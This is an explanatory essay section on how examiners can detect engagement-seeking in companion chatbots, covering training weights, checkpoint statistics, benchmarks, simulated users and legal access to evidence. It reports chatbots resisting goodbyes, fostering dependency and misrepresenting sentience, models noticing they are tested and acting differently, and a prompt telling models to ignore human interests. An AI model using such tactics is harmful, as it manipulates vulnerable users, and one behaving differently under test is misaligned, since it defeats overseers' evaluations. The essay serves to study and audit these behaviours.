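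Records of rejected safeguards are useful too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that, after OpenAI's study with MIT found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users, safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. The idea made no progress for months. Three employees said that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. That criticism was fair, but a reminder to take a break is a simple precaution. OpenAI had added such reminders by October 2025, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Internal records could show whether anyone had worried that the reminders would reduce use.

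An auditor also has to trace how user data reaches the generator. Ratings may train a reward model, conversations may become examples for further training, and an app may add notes about a user to each prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), on a set of voice models, states that the training data includes information that users provide or generate. An auditor would need to know whether that information includes ratings, session lengths or return visits, and how much weight each user's data gets.

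### Why heavy users count for more

A system can come to favour compulsive users even if its objective has no term for compulsion or time spent. Suppose a companion app has 90 ordinary users, who each receive 5 replies a day, and 10 heavy users, who each receive 100. The heavy users are 10 percent of users but receive 69 percent of the replies (1,000 of 1,450).

Now suppose that a clingy style raises approval by 0.2 points among heavy users and lowers it by 0.3 points among ordinary users. If training gives every person equal weight, the average change in approval is

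0.10 × 0.2 − 0.90 × 0.3 = −0.25,

so training discourages the clingy style. If it gives every reply equal weight, the average change is

0.69 × 0.2 − 0.31 × 0.3 ≈ +0.045,

so training encourages it. Unlike the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, this one doesn't need to recognize which users are susceptible.

The problem can then reinforce itself. If half of the ordinary users leave because they dislike the new style, the heavy users' share of replies rises to 82 percent, and the clingy style's advantage in the next round of training more than doubles, to about 0.11.

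Heavy use and compulsive use don't always go together, as the novelist and the nurse show. The system favours compulsive users only if they supply more than their share of the data. Some compulsive users clearly supply a lot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them, and some had exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few months. A company can reduce the problem by giving each person equal weight or by capping the number of replies it uses from any one person.

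### Comparing training stages

Companies save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An examiner with access to them can run the same test conversations on checkpoints from before and after each training stage, which helps show which stage a behaviour came from.

Suppose the examiner runs 2,000 simulated dialogues with a checkpoint from before approval training and 2,000 with one from after it. The share of replies that resist a goodbye rises from 12 to 15 percent. The standard error of the difference is

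√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 2,000 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.0108,

or 1.08 percentage points. The gap of 3 points is therefore nearly three standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large less than 1 percent of the time. This would be good evidence that something in that stage made the model resist goodbyes more often. It wouldn't show that the company wanted this, or that any real person stayed longer.

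The calculation assumes that the dialogues are independent. Suppose each checkpoint faced its own 20 scenarios, with 100 dialogues per scenario. If dialogues from the same scenario had a correlation of just 0.05, the gap would shrink to about 1.1 standard errors. Using the same scenarios for both checkpoints avoids most of this problem.

Outsiders can usually compare only finished models, so they have to guess which stage of training matters. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how two models from each of four companies respond to a user's growing attachment. Models from the same company behaved more alike than models of similar size from different companies. The paper suggests that later training, which shapes a model's tone and manners, explains this. That is plausible, but the companies also use different data from the start of training.

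### Benchmarks of engagement-seeking

A benchmark is a standard set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. Another language model usually scores them, because people would take too long. Several benchmarks cover attempts to keep users engaged, but they define these attempts so differently that their percentages aren't comparable.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, all of them now old, with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour. "User retention" appeared in 77 percent of the relevant conversations on average, ranging from 41 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 percent for Llama 3 70B. DarkBench defines retention as trying to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is, so a chatbot could meet the definition without trying to stop the user from leaving.

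Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, define retention as keeping a conversation going beyond the user's need for information, for instance with follow-up questions. They tested four models on 368 prompts based on Reddit posts about AI companionship, and found that the replies encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries. However, a good doctor may also ask follow-up questions. The AI model that judged the replies also found more of every behaviour in longer ones, so a company might improve its retention score just by making its chatbot's replies shorter.

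INTIMA used one judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used three for the same behaviours, and all three gave different answers in only about 1.6 percent of cases. This suggests the judges are fairly consistent, but they could still share the same mistake.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* covers ten models and 48,540 simulated conversations. In emotional conversations, the models avoided soliciting continued engagement only 1.7 percent of the time. Either nearly all chatbots do this, or the criterion is broad enough to include ordinary politeness, such as offering to talk again. Either way, the test is little use for telling models apart because almost every conversation fails it. Experts agreed with the judge in 80.5 percent of assessments across the benchmark, and the team is still reviewing several definitions. MIT Media Lab also cautions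 that the scores don't measure effects on users or how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 969 opening messages based on ones that real people sent to ChatGPT. About a third are unchanged, and language models rewrote the rest. The benchmark checks the replies against nine requirements, one of which prohibits engagement hooks, tactics that extend the conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for.

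Across all nine requirements, Grok-4.7 failed 13.8 percent of checks, GPT-6 Astra 19.2 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6 percent. Grok-3 had failed 67.3 percent 19 months before Grok-4.7 came out, so companies can improve their models quickly. But engagement hooks are only one of the nine requirements, and a model's overall score can improve while it gets worse on one of them. Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better overall than its predecessor, but its rate of failing to disclose that it was an AI rose by 16.3 percentage points.

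HumaneBench, created by the public benefit corporation Building Humane Technology (Rumage, 2025), tests how easily instructions can make a model act against its users' interests. According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, the researchers gave 15 models 800 prompts under different instructions. ForkLog reports that the models behaved acceptably by default, but 67 percent became harmful when a simple prompt told them to ignore human interests. A companion app could therefore use a model with a good score and make it harmful with a few lines of instructions. An examiner should test the finished app as well as the model.

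Results can depend on which AI model does the judging. In CoMPASS, Claude Sonnet 4 played users who grew more attached to a chatbot over as many as 12 exchanges, and ordinary users for comparison. Two AI judges scored the 800 dialogues and ranked the eight models almost identically, but in 10 of 24 comparisons they disagreed about whether the growing attachment had a significant effect. One judge gave the lowest score to 52 percent of replies, and the other to 9 percent. Rankings are therefore more reliable than the size of any difference, and a comparison between checkpoints should use the same judge throughout, with people checking a sample.

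### OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance

Developers can draw test cases from real conversations that outsiders never see. *Brainrot* searched the technical documents of seven model families from 2022 to 2025 and found little about addiction in them. OpenAI has since published more on the subject than most of these documents contained.

In October 2025, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance. An automated grader rated 97 percent of the new model's replies as complying with the company's policy, up from 50 percent for the previous version. Clinicians found a smaller improvement, with 42 percent fewer undesired answers, but they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, so the two results don't conflict. Across several mental health topics, the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of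 the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company builds its main safety tests around cases that existing models handle poorly. Such tests make progress easy to see but can exaggerate it, because a new model would probably do better on its predecessor's failures even if it failed just as often elsewhere.

The voice models' results show how much the choice of prompts matters. OpenAI tested emotional reliance both with prompts that it had generated and with recordings from users who had agreed to share them. Higher scores are better:

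| Voice model | Generated prompts, old to new | Real prompts, old to new |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size | 0.72 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.82 |
| Mini | 0.72 to 0.89 | 0.78 to 0.78 |

The large improvement on generated prompts didn't appear on real ones. The full-size model's decline was not statistically significant. OpenAI had built the real set around cases where the old models fell short, which should have favoured the new ones. The company suggests that real conversations are more ambiguous, have longer histories and include more persistent attempts to steer the model.

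These tests also cover only part of what an examiner wants to know. A chatbot could discourage emotional dependence and still try to prolong every conversation. OpenAI's example of an improved reply encourages the user to spend time with other people, then ends with a question about why talking to ChatGPT feels easier. The question may be caring, but it also invites another message, and INTIMA's judge might well have labelled it as retention.

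### What simulated users can and can't show

Simulated users are good for exposing the tactics a chatbot uses to keep people from leaving, because they can say goodbye thousands of times, in many moods and styles, without putting anyone at risk. But how long a simulated user stays depends on its instructions. The simulated users in CoMPASS were instructed to keep escalating even when the chatbot pushed back, so their persistence can't show how hard the chatbot is to leave.

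Even when simulated users can leave a conversation, their behaviour can't measure wanting unless researchers have shown that it predicts what real people do. A simulated user doesn't get tired, have other plans or miss the app the next morning. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), simulated users could abandon a conversation, but an assistant's abandonment rate had almost no relationship with how often it solved the user's problem (r = 0.106). Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest abandonment rate, 4.7 percent, and a middling success rate. Real people might behave like this, or they might stay longer with an unhelpful assistant because they still need an answer.

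Real chat logs can suggest which tactics to test on people. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot sent it. They went on more than 50 percent longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and deeply absorbed users may both have more of these exchanges and talk longer. Randomizing the chatbot's replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did with replies to goodbyes, would show whether its messages prolong conversations.

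### How to game a test

Once a test affects sales or regulation, a company has a reason to improve its score without improving its product. The simplest way is to train on the published prompts. Kran and colleagues recommend using DarkBench to train models out of manipulative behaviour. This training might help, but a good score on DarkBench would then be weak evidence of how the model handles other prompts.

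Huang and colleagues guarded against this by keeping 229 longer conversations secret. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released after the opening messages became public, also had the lowest failure rates on the secret set (20.1 and 24.0 percent), so their progress wasn't limited to the published messages.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. The GPT-6 Astra card describes cases in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, and lists awareness of testing as a limitation of OpenAI's alignment results. Singh and colleagues saw no sign that their models suspected a test, but a model could behave differently without mentioning its suspicion.

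Suppressing one tactic can encourage another. A chatbot that loses points for pleading when users say goodbye could learn to start an exciting story just before a user's usual bedtime, or the app could send a notification the next morning. A test of goodbye replies would miss both. If the chatbot does better on that test but people exceed their own limits as often as before, the examiner should look for a different tactic, or for a cause outside the chatbot's replies.

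### Who can obtain the evidence

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot's behaviour, but training records and most usage data stay inside the company unless it publishes them or someone with legal power demands them.

In American civil cases, plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for running addictive apps that harm young people. Scientific American's *Do you think these social media apps are addictive?* describes the trial as the first of its kind. The verdict doesn't measure how many people use the apps compulsively. It also provides little evidence about whether generating content makes the problem worse, because the platforms are known mainly for selecting content.

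Families have also sued Character Technologies and OpenAI over the suicides of teenagers who had become attached to chatbots. The complaints contain allegations, not court findings, as Huang and colleagues point out about the lawsuits they cite. Chat transcripts can show what a chatbot wrote to one person, but the plaintiffs would need the training records to show that the company had rewarded such replies. A settlement could end a case before those records became public.

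Regulators can seek evidence about more than one user. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. In Europe, the Digital Services Act lets the European Commission order very large platforms to explain their algorithms and approved researchers request data. The Commission and researchers could use these powers to learn what a major feed is optimized for and how it affects users, but a companion app with 50,000 users is far too small to count as a very large platform. The EU's AI Act also prohibits some manipulative techniques, whatever the size of the company.

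American states have focused specifically on companion chatbots. MIT Media Lab reports that its research was a key inspiration for California's Senate Bill 243, and Nebraska legislators introduced a Saving Human Connection Act in January 2026. The most useful laws for an examiner would require companies to keep reward functions, launch reports and checkpoints, and to hand them over on request. Once a company has deleted an old checkpoint, it can't repeat the goodbye test on that version, even under a court order.
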